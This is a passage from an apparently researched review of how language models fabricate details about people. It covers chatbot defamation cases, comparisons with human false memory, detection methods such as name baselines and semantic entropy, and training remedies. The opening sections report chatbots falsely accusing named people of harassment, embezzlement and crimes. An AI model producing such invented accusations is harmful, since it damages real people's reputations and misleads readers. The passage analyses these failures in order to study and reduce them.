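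Another law professor, Eugene Volokh, had asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether sexual harassment by professors was a problem at American law schools, and requested at least five examples with quotations from newspapers. One example accused Turley of harassing a student on a class trip to Alaska and cited an article in the *Washington Post*. The answer got Turley's name and profession right, but little else. There was no such trip, complaint or article, and he has never taught at Georgetown, where the answer placed him.

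Volokh's request specified the kind of story, the number of culprits and the type of evidence. The model then had to supply names, and Turley was a likely candidate because newspapers often quote him on legal disputes. His frequent comments on scandals may have contributed, but there is no evidence that the model confused him with someone of the same name. Turley responded with a newspaper column and did not sue at the time. ChatGPT later stopped producing his name for a while, as it did with Hood's.

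In Walters's case, a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT correctly summarised passages that Riehl pasted in. When he gave it a link to the document instead, it first replied that it could not open links, then produced a summary in which the foundation's founder accused Walters of embezzling money as its treasurer. The foundation and its founder were real, but Walters had never been its treasurer and had no part in the lawsuit.

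A legal complaint needs a defendant and an alleged wrong, and embezzlement is a typical charge against a treasurer. Walters had no link to any such crime, so his name probably came from its association with gun rights. The model had not read the page, though its error resembles a misreading. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for the company, partly because Riehl had seen warnings about errors and had not believed the summary.

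#### Jeffrey Battle and a ruling from Munich

Unlike these five cases, the one described in Akin Gump's *Microsoft Faces Defamation Lawsuit in Maryland* (2023) is a clear confusion of namesakes. Jeffrey Battle, a businessman, sued Microsoft because a summary in its Bing search engine allegedly attributed to him another man's conviction for seditious conspiracy, that of Jeffrey Leon Battle. Each fact in such a summary may be true of somebody, as in the biography that merged two men called Dick Hanley.

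A Munich court decided in late May 2026 that AI-generated search summaries count as the operator's own statements, according to *German Court Holds Search Engines Liable for AI-Generated Errors* (2026). The ruling could make it harder for search operators in Germany to blame the pages that their systems misread.

The next table compares the explanations.

| Person | Template | Name near real crimes | Namesake or misread page | Did the prompt supply the genre? |
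|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holmen | Strong | No evidence | No evidence | Not in the question, but the earlier chat is unpublished |
| Bernklau | Weak | Strong | Misread pages plausible | No |
| Hood | Weak | Strong | Not needed | Partly, in one published exchange |
| Turley | Strong | Possible | No evidence | Yes |
| Walters | Strong | No evidence | Page not read | Yes |
| Battle | Weak | No evidence | Strong (namesake) | Unknown |

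Only some of these accusations involve crimes that other people committed. Language models blamed Bernklau and Battle for other people's crimes, and Hood for the crimes of people he had exposed. The accusations against Turley and Walters seem to have been invented to fit the requested text. The accusation against Holmen may have been too, although parts of it could come from a real case that nobody has identified.

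### Why the cases can't show how common accusations are

We hear about a false accusation only if someone sees it, recognises it as false and makes it public. Most people never ask a chatbot about themselves, and a stranger who reads an accusation may believe it or ignore it. Journalists are also more likely to report a false claim that someone committed murder than one that gets their employer wrong. Even a careful count of published cases would therefore miss an unknown number of others.

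The number of questions that produced no accusation is also missing, so the public cases don't establish how often chatbots falsely accuse people. Suppose people have asked chatbots 600 million questions about named individuals, and six false accusations have become public. If every false accusation becomes public, the rate is one in 100 million questions. If only one false accusation in 10,000 becomes public, there have been 60,000, and the rate is one in 10,000 questions.

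To get a better estimate, researchers would need to ask current models neutral questions about a random sample of people and check every answer. Staufer and Morehouse came closest when they tested models on how many people someone had killed, but their prompts pushed for a value, so the results don't show how often a model would make an accusation in reply to a neutral question. The people in the published cases aren't a random sample either, since a court reporter or a whistleblower runs a risk of being falsely accused that an electrical engineer does not. Several of the accusations also came from models that their developers have since replaced.

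## Do models and people err for the same reason?

Readers who thought a passage was about Helen Keller wrongly remembered it mentioning blindness, and Copilot said a court reporter had committed crimes from the trials he had covered. These errors can have different causes even though they look alike. Researchers can compare people and models more directly by giving both a standard psychological test of false memory.

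### The word that was not on the list

In the Deese–Roediger–McDermott test, people study a list of words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", that are all associated with a missing word, "sleep". Psychologists call the missing word the lure. It resembles a default detail because the theme of the list makes it likely, even though the list doesn't include it.

Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, gave people lists of 12 words and asked them to recall each list straight away. They "recalled" the lures 40% of the time. In *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm*, participants recalled an average of 38.7 of the 50 words they had studied and 2.13 of the five lures (43%). For recognition tests, in which people judge whether they studied a given word, papers on AI systems quote human rates of about 55% and 70%. Stadler,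 Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, tested 36 lists and found large differences in how often they produced the error.

The review *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm* reports that people are highly confident in their false memories of words that weren't on a list they studied, and that these memories can last for weeks or months. Warning people before they study a list makes the error less common but doesn't eliminate it. According to *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes*, the error happens because the studied words also activate a related idea, such as sleep, and people then fail to check whether the word that comes to mind was really on the list.

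### Models with the list in front of them

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave the test to six open models. The first message contained 12 lists, and the next 168 messages each asked whether a particular word had been on one of them. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a similar test with 120 words from eight lists.

| Model | Lures accepted | Other unstudied words accepted |
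|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% |

The larger open models made almost no errors, while de Langis and colleagues quote an error rate of 70% for people on the same lists. Qwen2 7B accepted about a third of all unstudied words, related or not, so it was biased toward answering yes. GPT-4.1 accepted lures more often than other words, but by only 6 percentage points, which Cao and colleagues count as a human-like effect. Two small open models in the same study accepted no lures at all.

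However, this is not a fair test of memory. *When Context Changes* (2026) notes that earlier statements remain fully visible in a model's context window. The equivalent for a person would be taking the test with the list in front of them. Cao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 solve arithmetic problems before the test, but it still recognised every studied word, presumably because the list remained in the prompt.

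To test parametric memory instead, researchers would have to train a model on the word lists and then ask about "sleep" without including the lists in the prompt. The experiments that trained models on invented biographies come closer to this design.

Even a visible list doesn't guarantee accuracy. Cao and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 a list of 980 made-up pairs, each linking an object to a location, and asked whether particular pairs were on it. When an object and a location had each appeared in only one pair, the model wrongly accepted 16.9% of new combinations. When each had appeared in 20 pairs, that figure rose to 52.5%, though the model still recognised almost 99% of the real pairs. The new combinations resemble borrowed details, since both halves are familiar and only the link between them is false.

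### A match that depends on the cut-off

Text-embedding models, not chatbots, have the error rates closest to human ones. These models turn texts into vectors, placing texts with related meanings close together, so that search software can find relevant documents. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) used one to convert 24 published word lists into vectors. The system accepted a word as studied if its similarity to the list was above a chosen cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.82, it accepted 14 of the 24 lures (58.3%), close to the human rate of about 55% quoted in the paper.

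Barman and colleagues stress that they did not adjust the system to match people. They chose a cut-off of 0.82 because no unrelated word passed it, but any higher cut-off would also have kept the unrelated words out, and they describe their choice as a convention. The choice strongly affects which lures the system accepts. The paper gives similarities for four lures: 0.819 for "rough", 0.821 for "sleep", 0.830 for "needle" and 0.835 for "sweet". A cut-off of 0.81 would accept all four. One of 0.84 would reject them all and still accept the studied words in these lists, which scored 1.000, presumably because each one matched itself.

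*The Price of Meaning* (2026), by the same team, reports that the same embedding model again accepted 58.3% of the lures, this time with a cut-off of 0.864, while a second embedding model accepted 20.8%. Human rates also vary, so anything from 40% to 70% could have counted as a match. The 58.3% figure is therefore poor evidence that embedding models err as often as people do. The results are better evidence that lures score higher than unrelated words in these models, since the unrelated words for the same four lists averaged only 0.67–0.70.

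*The Price of Meaning* also contains a proof that some systems can't avoid this error. Suppose a system scores each word with a linear function of its vector, and the lure's vector is a weighted average of the studied words' vectors, with weights aᵢ that are never negative and add up to 1. Then:

score of lure = Σ aᵢ × (score of word i) ≥ lowest score of any studied word

If three studied words score 0.86, 0.88 and 0.93, a lure that is their equally weighted average scores 0.89, so any cut-off that accepts all three words also accepts the lure. Real lures are only close to such an average, so the proof also requires the studied words to pass the cut-off by a large enough margin. A typical item is at risk of being wrongly accepted because it lies in the middle of the items it is typical of.

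The proof doesn't cover systems that keep an exact record. When Barman and colleagues put the lists in a chat model's prompt, the model accepted none of the lures. They argue that people make the error because they have no such record, but did not test this.

### Human memory as a generative network

Spens and Burgess (2024), in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, use two networks to simulate how typical details enter human memory. The first represents the hippocampus, a brain region that helps to record new events. This network stores each event after a single exposure, then replays the stored events to train the second network, which represents parts of the cortex. The second network compresses each event into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the event from them, relying on what similar events have in common. As a memory ages, recall depends increasingly on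 the second network.

The simulation makes several human-like errors. After training on images of handwritten digits, the second network rebuilt each digit in a more standard form, so two sevens looked more alike than the originals. The formula for remembered birth years makes engineers more alike in the same way. When Spens and Burgess gave the simulation word lists, it often recalled the lures, especially with longer lists, as people do. In this version, the first network stores unpredictable details separately and leaves the second to regenerate the predictable ones. Graesser and colleagues proposed something similar for scripts.

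Spens and Burgess (2026), in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, used a language model, Mistral 7B, as the second network. They trained each copy of it on Wikipedia articles about a different topic, then on "The War of the Ghosts", and asked it to continue the story from the opening words. The copies added details that suited their topics. The copy trained on health articles wrote that a doctor bandaged the wounded man, and the copy trained on sport articles wrote that the men played football.

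Another of their tests resembles asking about a sparsely documented person. They asked Mistral about short stories before and after training it on them. Before training, it answered that a woman called Jane was late for her first day at work because of a traffic delay, and added that this was a common reason. In the story she had overslept, as the model correctly answered after training. After further training on other stories, its version of Jane's story became an equally ordinary one about saving up for a house. The model therefore gave typical details both before it was trained on the story and after later training had displaced it. These are only examples, and the model didn't always guess before training. When asked what had happened to another character's wife, it answered that this wasn't in the story.

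Spens and Burgess say they are not arguing that language models mirror the brain. A chatbot without retrieval has no counterpart to their first network, because nothing in it reliably stores an event after one exposure. In their 2026 model, retrieval serves as that network.

### Is "confabulation" a better word?

In medicine, confabulation means producing false memories without intending to deceive. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, prefer the term to "hallucination" because it doesn't suggest that a model perceives things, and because healthy people also confabulate. They define confabulation as an impulse to turn the available information into a consistent story, inventing plausible details where needed.

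To support this definition, Sui and colleagues had a classifier rate how story-like true and false replies were, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one set of dialogues, the false replies averaged 0.620 and the true ones 0.518, but people had written those replies. In a set where ChatGPT had written the false replies, the averages were much closer, at 0.655 for false replies and 0.638 for true ones. More story-like replies also tended to be more coherent, but story-likeness accounted for almost none of the variation in coherence.

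"Confabulation" describes the doctorate the model invented for Tarcsafi better than "hallucination" does, because the model was filling a gap. But a patient who confabulates has usually lost or confused memories of real events, so readers may take the word to mean that the model once had the correct information.

### How far the analogy goes

People and models both fall back on general knowledge when specific evidence is weak, but any system that tries to minimise its errors should do this. For example, an insurer that doesn't know a customer's age may assume the average age of its customers, which isn't a sign of human-like memory. The resemblance shows that people and models face the same problem, but not whether they solve it in the same way.

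People and models can also both add facts they associate with a well-known name. The human error is easier to excuse, because the passage in the Keller experiment was presented as being about Keller, whereas the texts that Wang and Song gave to GPT-5.6 Luna described ordinary people who shared celebrities' names.

The analogy with human memory is much weaker for someone absent from the model's training data. Participants in memory experiments had read the story or seen the room, so they had an experience to distort. A model may never have processed a word about Tarcsafi. The closest human comparison is a stranger who is given the name and has to write a biography by guessing rather than remembering. The comparison with memory works better for partly documented people, such as Martin Monperrus.

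People can sometimes also check where a memory came from, and realise, for example, that they imagined a word rather than read it. The word-list test shows how often this check fails. People are confident in the lures, much as Zucchet and colleagues' model was overconfident about people missing from its training. There is less evidence that models can check their sources. Their activations often show whether a name is familiar, but that is different from showing which document a fact came from.

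An external record makes such checks easier. *eMEM* (2026) describes an agent that records what it observes and can search those records later. The researchers asked it to verify which objects had been in a particular room, after mixing in a similar object that had not. The agent scored 86.7 out of 100 over 60 trials. This score measures how well it used its records, not what a model can detect about its own weights.

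Pressure to answer can lead both people and models to guess, as Bellezza and Bower argued for students and Kang and colleagues showed for a model. In both cases, a false answer is weak evidence of what the person or model has stored. The pressure can last much longer in a model, because post-training can make it tend to guess in every later conversation, while a participant responds to the instructions of one experiment.

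### What the analogy predicts

Much of what the analogy with human false memory gets right also follows from the training loss. For example, people who study longer lists of related words are more likely to falsely remember the lure, a related word that was not on the list. A model should similarly become more likely to add a doctorate after a text has mentioned a laboratory, a patent and a professional society, because each of these makes a doctorate more probable. The analogy helps predict new results only where it predicts something that these probabilities don't.

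Models and people may differ in how they handle unusual details. In Quent's virtual kitchen, people remembered very surprising locations better than mildly surprising ones. The calculation with Leeds and Budapest suggests the opposite for a model, which needs stronger evidence to give a rarer birthplace instead of the typical one. But a surprising detail also causes a larger loss during training, which might help the model learn it. Researchers could test this by training a model on invented engineers with common, uncommon and bizarre birthplaces, mentioning each engineer equally often.

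If models forget as people do, a model that loses an engineer's birthplace during later training should replace it with a typical one, because people's memories drift towards the typical as details fade. If interference between similar names causes the loss, the model should instead give the birthplace of someone with a similar name. Jane's story became more ordinary, which fits the first explanation, but Kaplan and colleagues found that new facts mainly disturbed facts about similar names, which fits the second. To separate the two, researchers would have to count how many of the model's wrong birthplaces are typical of engineers and how many belong to people with similar names.

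## Can the pattern be used to detect fabrications?

Default details should stay the same when only the name in a question changes. A detector can use this by comparing a detail's probability for the person in question with its probability for other people. The simplest score is:

score = ln p(detail | name) − ln p(detail | generic person)

The two probabilities come from the same sentence, once with the person's name and once with a phrase such as "this engineer". Suppose a model gives a doctorate a probability of 0.90 for Ilona Tarcsafi and 0.85 for "this engineer". The score is ln(0.90/0.85), or about 0.06, because the name barely changes the probability. If the model gives Budapest as the birthplace a probability of 0.30 with the name and 0.001 without it, the name makes Budapest 300 times as likely, and the score is about 5.7. Someone who looked only at the model's confidence would trust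 the doctorate more, although its probability depends far less on the name.

The generic phrase has to include the occupation. Doctorates are much rarer among people in general than among engineers with published biographies, so comparing Tarcsafi with "this person" could give a high score to a doctorate the model supplied by default.

A high score shows only that the answer depends on the name. "Budapest" may score high just because "Tarcsafi" looks Hungarian. Comparing Tarcsafi with other Hungarian names would remove that effect. The table shows both comparisons, using invented probabilities.

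| Detail | Tarcsafi | "This engineer" | Other Hungarian names | Score against "this engineer" | Score against similar names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate (default) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Budapest (name-cued) | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.28 | 5.7 | 0.07 |
| A colleague's patent (borrowed) | 0.20 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Work on transformers (true) | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

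The borrowed patent passes both comparisons because the model would attribute it to hardly anyone else. It even scores higher than the true detail, because many engineers work on transformers and very few hold that patent.

### WikiMem

Staufer built both comparisons into WikiMem, a dataset and scoring method for finding out which facts about a person a model has memorised. The score is:

s = [ln p(v | name) − ln p(v | generic)] − α × average of [ln p(v | similar name) − ln p(v | generic)]

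Staufer sets α to 1. The generic terms then cancel, so the score is the difference between the value for the name and the value for similar names. Staufer makes the similar names by scrambling letters, turning "Jane Doe" into "Enaj Doe" or "Jane Eod". The scrambled half of each name has no clear origin, so this baseline may remove only part of the effect of a Hungarian name. Using real names of other Hungarians would be a stricter test.

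For each fact, Staufer ranked the true value against 100 values taken from other people, and counted the fact as memorised if the true value came first. The test covered five attributes, including occupation and birthplace, for 100 people with a large web presence and 100 with a small one. Averaged over 11 wordings, LLaMA 3.1 8B ranked the true value first 38.8% of the time for the well-known group and 22.4% for the lesser-known group. When a fact counted as memorised if any one wording succeeded, the rate for the well-known group rose above 80%. A detector that relied on a single wording could therefore miss many facts the model has memorised.

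To detect fabrications, someone would have to score the model's own answer instead of the true value, and Staufer did not test this. Even then, a low score would not prove that an answer is false, since a default such as "right-handed" is usually correct.

### Adding noise to the name

Lee, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing LLM Hallucination from Within*, tested a related idea on biographies. Their method, SHINE, adds random noise to the numbers that represent the name inside the model, then measures how much the model's predictions for the biography change. The predictions should change a lot if the text draws on what the model has learned about the person, and only a little if the text would suit anyone.

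With three open models, SHINE caught 95–99% of the biographies of people unfamiliar to the models and wrongly flagged 11–20% of the accurate biographies of familiar people. However, these groups were easy to separate. The familiar people were those the model could identify from its own biography of them. For the unfamiliar group, the researchers took names the model had failed to identify and gave each a wrong occupation. The test therefore left out people who were only slightly familiar to a model.

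Noise also hides where a name comes from. If the model predicted Budapest because the name looks Hungarian, the noise should change that prediction too, so the guess could be mistaken for knowledge. So could a borrowed patent, for the same reason.

### Hiding the name

To select the known people, Lee and colleagues had the model write a biography, masked the name, and asked the model who it was about. They didn't report how often the model answered correctly. The idea behind this masked-name test is that a few specific facts may identify one person, but a doctorate, an IEEE membership and a career at a large company fit thousands of engineers.

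The test is closely related to the baseline score. For any consistent set of probabilities, Bayes' rule gives:

ln p(details | name) − ln p(details) = ln p(name | details) − ln p(name)

The left side measures how much the name raises the probability of the details, and the right side measures how much the details raise the probability of the name. In practice the two tests can disagree, because a model's probabilities may not be consistent. Models often learn a fact in only one direction, so a model that can name Tarcsafi's employer may not name Tarcsafi when given the employer.

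Yang, Sun and Wan (2023), in *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection*, measured how well such a test works. They asked ChatGPT for short encyclopedia articles on 300 subjects, not all of them people, divided into three equal groups by number of Google results. Annotators marked an article as non-factual if it contained any false or unverifiable claim. They marked 40 of the 100 articles on the least-covered subjects and 14 of the 100 on the most-covered ones.

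In the better of two versions, ChatGPT turned each article into a list of requirements without the subject's name. It then had to name something that met the requirements and state what percentage of them that thing met. The article passed if the name exactly matched the subject's and the percentage was above 90.

| Articles | Non-factual articles caught | Flagged articles that were non-factual |
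|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 77% | 48% |
| Least-covered subjects | 85% | 51% |
| Most-covered subjects | 64% | 31% |

About half of the flagged articles were therefore accurate. Many of these false alarms occurred because the test required names to match exactly. For example, ChatGPT answered "Max Emanuel, Elector of Bavaria" when the subject was "Maximilian II Emanuel". The test also missed outdated facts, such as the number of teams in the National Hockey League, because the model had learned the old number and could still identify the league. Even so, the test did much better than asking ChatGPT directly whether each article was factual, since ChatGPT then answered yes for all 300.

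*Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention for Large Language Models* (Luo, Xiao and Ma, 2023) avoids the matching problem by using probabilities. Before following an instruction, the model explains each concept in it. Software then hides the concept's name in the explanation and measures the probability the model assigns to that name. With four open models, this score separated instructions about real concepts from instructions about invented ones with an AUROC of about 0.92. The best alternative reached 0.87 for one model and no more than 0.74 for the others. The test used 180 concepts from fields such as medicine and did not include people.

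*InterrogateLLM* (2024) describes a similar method that reconstructs the question from the answer several times and compares the results with the original. *CHORD* (2026) still uses it as a baseline for newer detectors.

The masked-name test can expose details cued by the name as well as defaults, because a detail such as being born in Budapest fits many engineers. But a single distinctive fact can be enough to identify someone. For example, a model might name Martin Monperrus from a mention of the software tool Astor, even if the biography also included an invented award. Requiring 90% of the details to match reduces this problem.

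The test could also expose some borrowed details. If the model connects the patent more strongly with Tarcsafi's colleague, it may name the colleague instead. The test would not help when two people share a name, because the model would give the expected name for either of them.

Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, ask the broader question of whether a model's training text mentioned a person at all. They give the model a few clues about the person and question it using strategies adapted from police interviews. A classifier then uses the similarity of the answers to judge whether the person was in the training text. It reached an AUROC of up to 0.97 for people. Their theory assumes that a model never produces true facts about someone absent from its training, but a default answer can be correct by luck. Knowing that a person was in the training text also doesn't show which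 details the model learned.

### Asking the same question again

The best-known detectors check whether a model gives consistent answers and don't use the person's name. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, samples several answers to the same prompt and checks each sentence of the original answer against them. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, groups the sampled answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups, which is higher when the answers vary more.

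If ten answers name Budapest four times, Szeged three times and Debrecen three times, the entropy is 1.09, as in the example with three awards. If all ten name Budapest, it is zero. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) explains that a model that has learned the answer well should concentrate its probability on it. But a model may also concentrate its probability on an answer that is only a guess.

Lee and colleagues compared both methods on their biographies:

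| Model | SelfCheckGPT: fabricated biographies caught | SelfCheckGPT: accurate ones flagged | Semantic entropy: fabricated biographies caught | Semantic entropy: accurate ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 51% | 18% | 88% | 15% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 63% | 13% | 98% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 16% | 6% | 92% | 22% |

Semantic entropy did well, so the invented biographies must usually have varied between samples. It did worse on short questions about invented foods, sports, medicines and similar things, where it detected only 65% of LLaMA 2's fabricated answers and SelfCheckGPT detected 18%. A short answer may contain only one detail that can vary, while a long biography contains many.

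Whole biographies are also harder to compare. *Verify when Uncertain* notes that it is often unclear whether two long passages agree, or whether a particular detail is a hallucination. If the dates and employers vary between samples, the biography could look unreliable as a whole even though every sample gives the same default doctorate. A detector would have to compare the samples detail by detail to isolate the doctorate, and that comparison would show perfect agreement.

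### When every sample agrees

Some default details recur across samples. In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024), Llama 2 repeated birth dates, birthplaces and professions when it made up notable people. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) lists errors that appear in every sample as a weakness of methods based on agreement between samples.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured this weakness on trivia and science questions. They sampled 15 answers at a temperature of 0.5 and called an error self-consistent if all 15 agreed with the model's most likely answer. Semantic entropy separated other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82–0.92, but for self-consistent errors its AUROC was 0.36–0.54, around chance or worse. Larger models made far fewer of the other errors but about as many self-consistent ones.

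A low temperature makes the problem worse. Suppose a model gives a doctorate a probability of 90% and a master's degree 10%. At a temperature of 1, all 15 samples will name the doctorate about 21% of the time. At 0.5, they will do so about 83% of the time.

Lee and colleagues give an example of a wrong answer that didn't vary. Asked which tennis world number one is the daughter of Melanie Molitor, LLaMA 2 answered "Serena Williams" in all ten samples. The correct answer is Martina Hingis. The detector SHINE flagged the error because adding noise to the question's key terms hardly changed the model's predictions. The seven other detectors tested all missed it.

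In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied answers cued by names. They invented 20,000 people and linked surnames to attributes such as birthplace. When the link had a strength of 0.9, the surname determined the attribute for 90% of people, and the rest received random values. They trained small models on half of these people. They then took 2,000 people from the training set, created a stranger to match each one by changing only the middle name, and asked the models where each person was born.

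Several detectors worked well when surnames carried no information about birthplace, but became much less accurate as the link between the two grew stronger. Increasingly, the models confidently gave strangers the birthplace that went with their surname. The same thing happened when the researchers trained an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model on the invented people.

The experiment counted every answer about a stranger as a hallucination, because the strangers did not exist. If they had been real members of this population, then at the highest strength, guessing from the surname would have been right at least 90% of the time. The detectors therefore failed to recognise guesses, many of which would have been true. Real surnames are a much weaker guide to someone's home town.

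Wang and colleagues also proved a trade-off for some simplified learners. A learner that generalises from a link between names and birthplaces will be confident about people who weren't in its examples, while one that only memorises its examples would be easy to check but couldn't use the link.

For real models, the researchers measured association by how often the terms in a question and its answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, relative to how often either appeared. On a set of short factual questions, models including GPT-5 repeated their answers more consistently when this association was stronger. For two open models, most detectors did barely better than chance on the questions with the strongest association.

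When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, one model answered the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. "Computer scientist" had about eight times as much overlap with the ACM as with the correct society. The model therefore seems to have based its answer on her occupation, as it does with a default detail. Comparing its answers for Adve and for "this computer scientist" might have exposed the error, since the model would probably give the ACM a high probability in both cases.

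### Asking a second model

Another model may not repeat the first one's mistake. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes a method called SAC3, which rewords the question and asks other models as well. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B consistently made an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time.

That figure may be too optimistic for obscure people. Llama 3.1 70B is five times as large as the other model and may have known many of the answers, but both models may know nothing about Tarcsafi. Models can also invent the same detail, as three of them did when they gave Monperrus a European Research Council grant. Any model that recognises Tarcsafi as a Hungarian name could guess Budapest, so agreement between models is weak evidence for a detail that they could guess from the name.

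A second model can help even without answering the question itself. Tan and colleagues gave one model's answer to another and trained a classifier on the second model's activations. For self-consistent errors, combining this classifier with one trained on the first model's activations raised the AUROC from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Larger second models helped most. This test also used trivia and science questions, and classifiers on activations have trouble with associated fabrications about people.

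### Filtering claims to meet an error rate

All these methods produce a score, so someone has to choose a cut-off below which a score is too low. Conformal filtering sets this cut-off so that the share of answers containing a false claim stays below a chosen limit. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach, in which software splits an answer into claims, scores each one and deletes those below the cut-off.

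Suppose researchers have checked every claim in 99 biographies and want at most 10% of filtered biographies to contain a false claim. For each biography, they find the lowest cut-off that would remove all its false claims. They sort the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and use the 90th. If a new biography comes from the same population, its cut-off is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so the chance that the 90th cut-off leaves a false claim in it is at most 10%.

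This guarantee holds even if the score is poor. If the score rates default details as highly as true ones, the filter needs a strict cut-off, which also removes many true claims. The filter can always meet its target by deleting everything, because an empty biography counts as error-free.

The guarantee is also an average over many people. Suppose 90% of requests concern well-documented people and 10% concern obscure people, and that a false claim remains in 2% of the filtered biographies for the first group and 82% for the second. The overall rate is 10%, so the filter meets its target even though most biographies of obscure people still contain a false claim. Researchers could calibrate the filter separately on obscure people, but they would first need enough fully checked biographies of them.

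Deleting claims can also leave a biography disjointed. Emmenegger and colleagues instead sample complete answers and accept only those that score above a cut-off, and abstaining is always an option. They score an answer by multiplying the scores of its claims, so ten claims scored at 0.95 each give 0.60, while three give 0.86. This can favour shorter biographies, which leave less room for invented details. In tests on biographies and mathematics problems, their method met the same error targets as deletion and produced more useful answers.

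### Checking outside sources

Outside evidence can show that a detail is false, whereas a model's probabilities show only how it answers. *Ever* (2023) describes a system that checks a biography sentence by sentence as the model writes it. The system picks out details such as dates, jobs and locations, turns them into questions, looks for evidence, and labels each detail true, false or "not enough information".

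The third label will often be the only one possible for a little-documented person. It can justify removing a detail, but it doesn't distinguish an invented birthplace from a true one that nobody put online. The annotators for Yang and colleagues searched Wikipedia and then official websites, but still had to count unverifiable claims as non-factual. Under that rule, an accurate biography of Tarcsafi would fail if no page mentioned Leeds.

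The evidence may also be wrong or concern someone else. A trade directory that listed the same wrong employer for Tarcsafi would confirm the model's mistake. A checker that searches by name alone could approve a biography that mixes up namesakes, as FActScore did with the two men called Dick Hanley. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* collected 500 names to test such biographies, each shared by an average of 4.6 Wikipedia subjects.

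### Which details each method can expose

These studies did not sort false details by origin, so most entries in the table are inferences from how the methods work.

| Method | Default details | Name-cued details | Borrowed details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a generic person | Exposes them if the description is the same | Misses them | Misses them |
| Comparison with similar names | Exposes them | Exposes them if the names suggest the same origin | Misses them |
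| Noise added to the name | Usually exposes them | Probably misses them | Probably misses them |
| Masked-name test | Exposes them unless other details identify the person | Exposes them unless other details identify the person | Exposes some, but not those from namesakes |
| Repeated sampling | Exposes them only if they vary | Exposes them only if they vary | Misses strong associations |
| Second model | Exposes them if the models have different defaults | Often misses them | Exposes them if the second model lacks the association |
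| Classifiers on activations | Usually expose them | Uncertain | Often miss them |
| Conformal filtering | Depends on the score | Depends on the score | Depends on the score |
| Outside sources | Expose them if a source covers the detail | Expose them if a source covers the detail | Expose them if the source identifies the right person |

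## Which changes to training and deployment reduce them?

A detector checks a detail after the model has produced it, but developers can also make the model less likely to invent one. They can train it to abstain, avoid training it to guess, teach it more facts, or give it documents when someone asks a question. Most of these measures have drawbacks, often that the model withholds true answers it could have given.

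### Teaching a model to abstain

Fine-tuning sets a model's default answer to unfamiliar questions, so the simplest remedy is to make that default "I don't know". Kang and colleagues did this by relabelling unfamiliar trivia questions with that answer. To find them, they sampled 12 answers per trivia question from the base model and counted the wrong ones. The labels therefore suit only that model. A larger model may give the correct birthplace where a smaller one gets it wrong, and the same label would train the larger model to answer "I don't know" anyway.

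Biographies are harder to relabel because someone would have to write a separate reply for each partly familiar person. A good reply about Ilona Tarcsafi, for example, would mention the work on transformers and leave out the birthplace. Kang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, adding 2 points for each true fact in a biography and subtracting 3 for each false one. Checking every fact was too slow and expensive, so a second model, called a reward model, estimated the points.

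The reward model may also lack the facts needed to check a statement. If its training examples include true statements that it can't verify, all with high scores, it learns to give unfamiliar statements high scores whether or not they are true. Reinforcement learning then rewards the main model for inventing things. Kang and colleagues avoided this by training a cautious reward model on text written by its own base model, Llama 2 7B. Statements unfamiliar to that base model were mostly false, so the reward model learned to give them low scores.

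In biographies, 47% of the facts were true after ordinary fine-tuning, 53% after reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, and 64% after reinforcement learning with a cautious one. The cautious version gave at least as many true facts as ordinary fine-tuning and far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the ordinary model invented a yellow dog. The cautious version described only a series of short films with puppets, which is still wrong about the format but much closer.

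The method did less well in a later comparison by Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*. When they applied it to Llama 3 8B, the model wrote biographies of about 21 claims, of which 33.2% were correct, compared with 32.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers attribute the difference from the original result to length, since the original model made only 2.7 claims per reply. Much of the original improvement may therefore have come from writing less. Short replies suit a person about whom the model has learned one fact, but they would leave out a lot about a well-documented person.

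Abstention training also works only where a model can distinguish guesses from recalled facts. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, it hardly reduced the fabrications that depended strongly on the person's name.

### When guessing pays

Reinforcement learning can discourage guessing by scoring a wrong answer below "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns 0. If c is the chance that an answer is right, then:

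expected score = c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1

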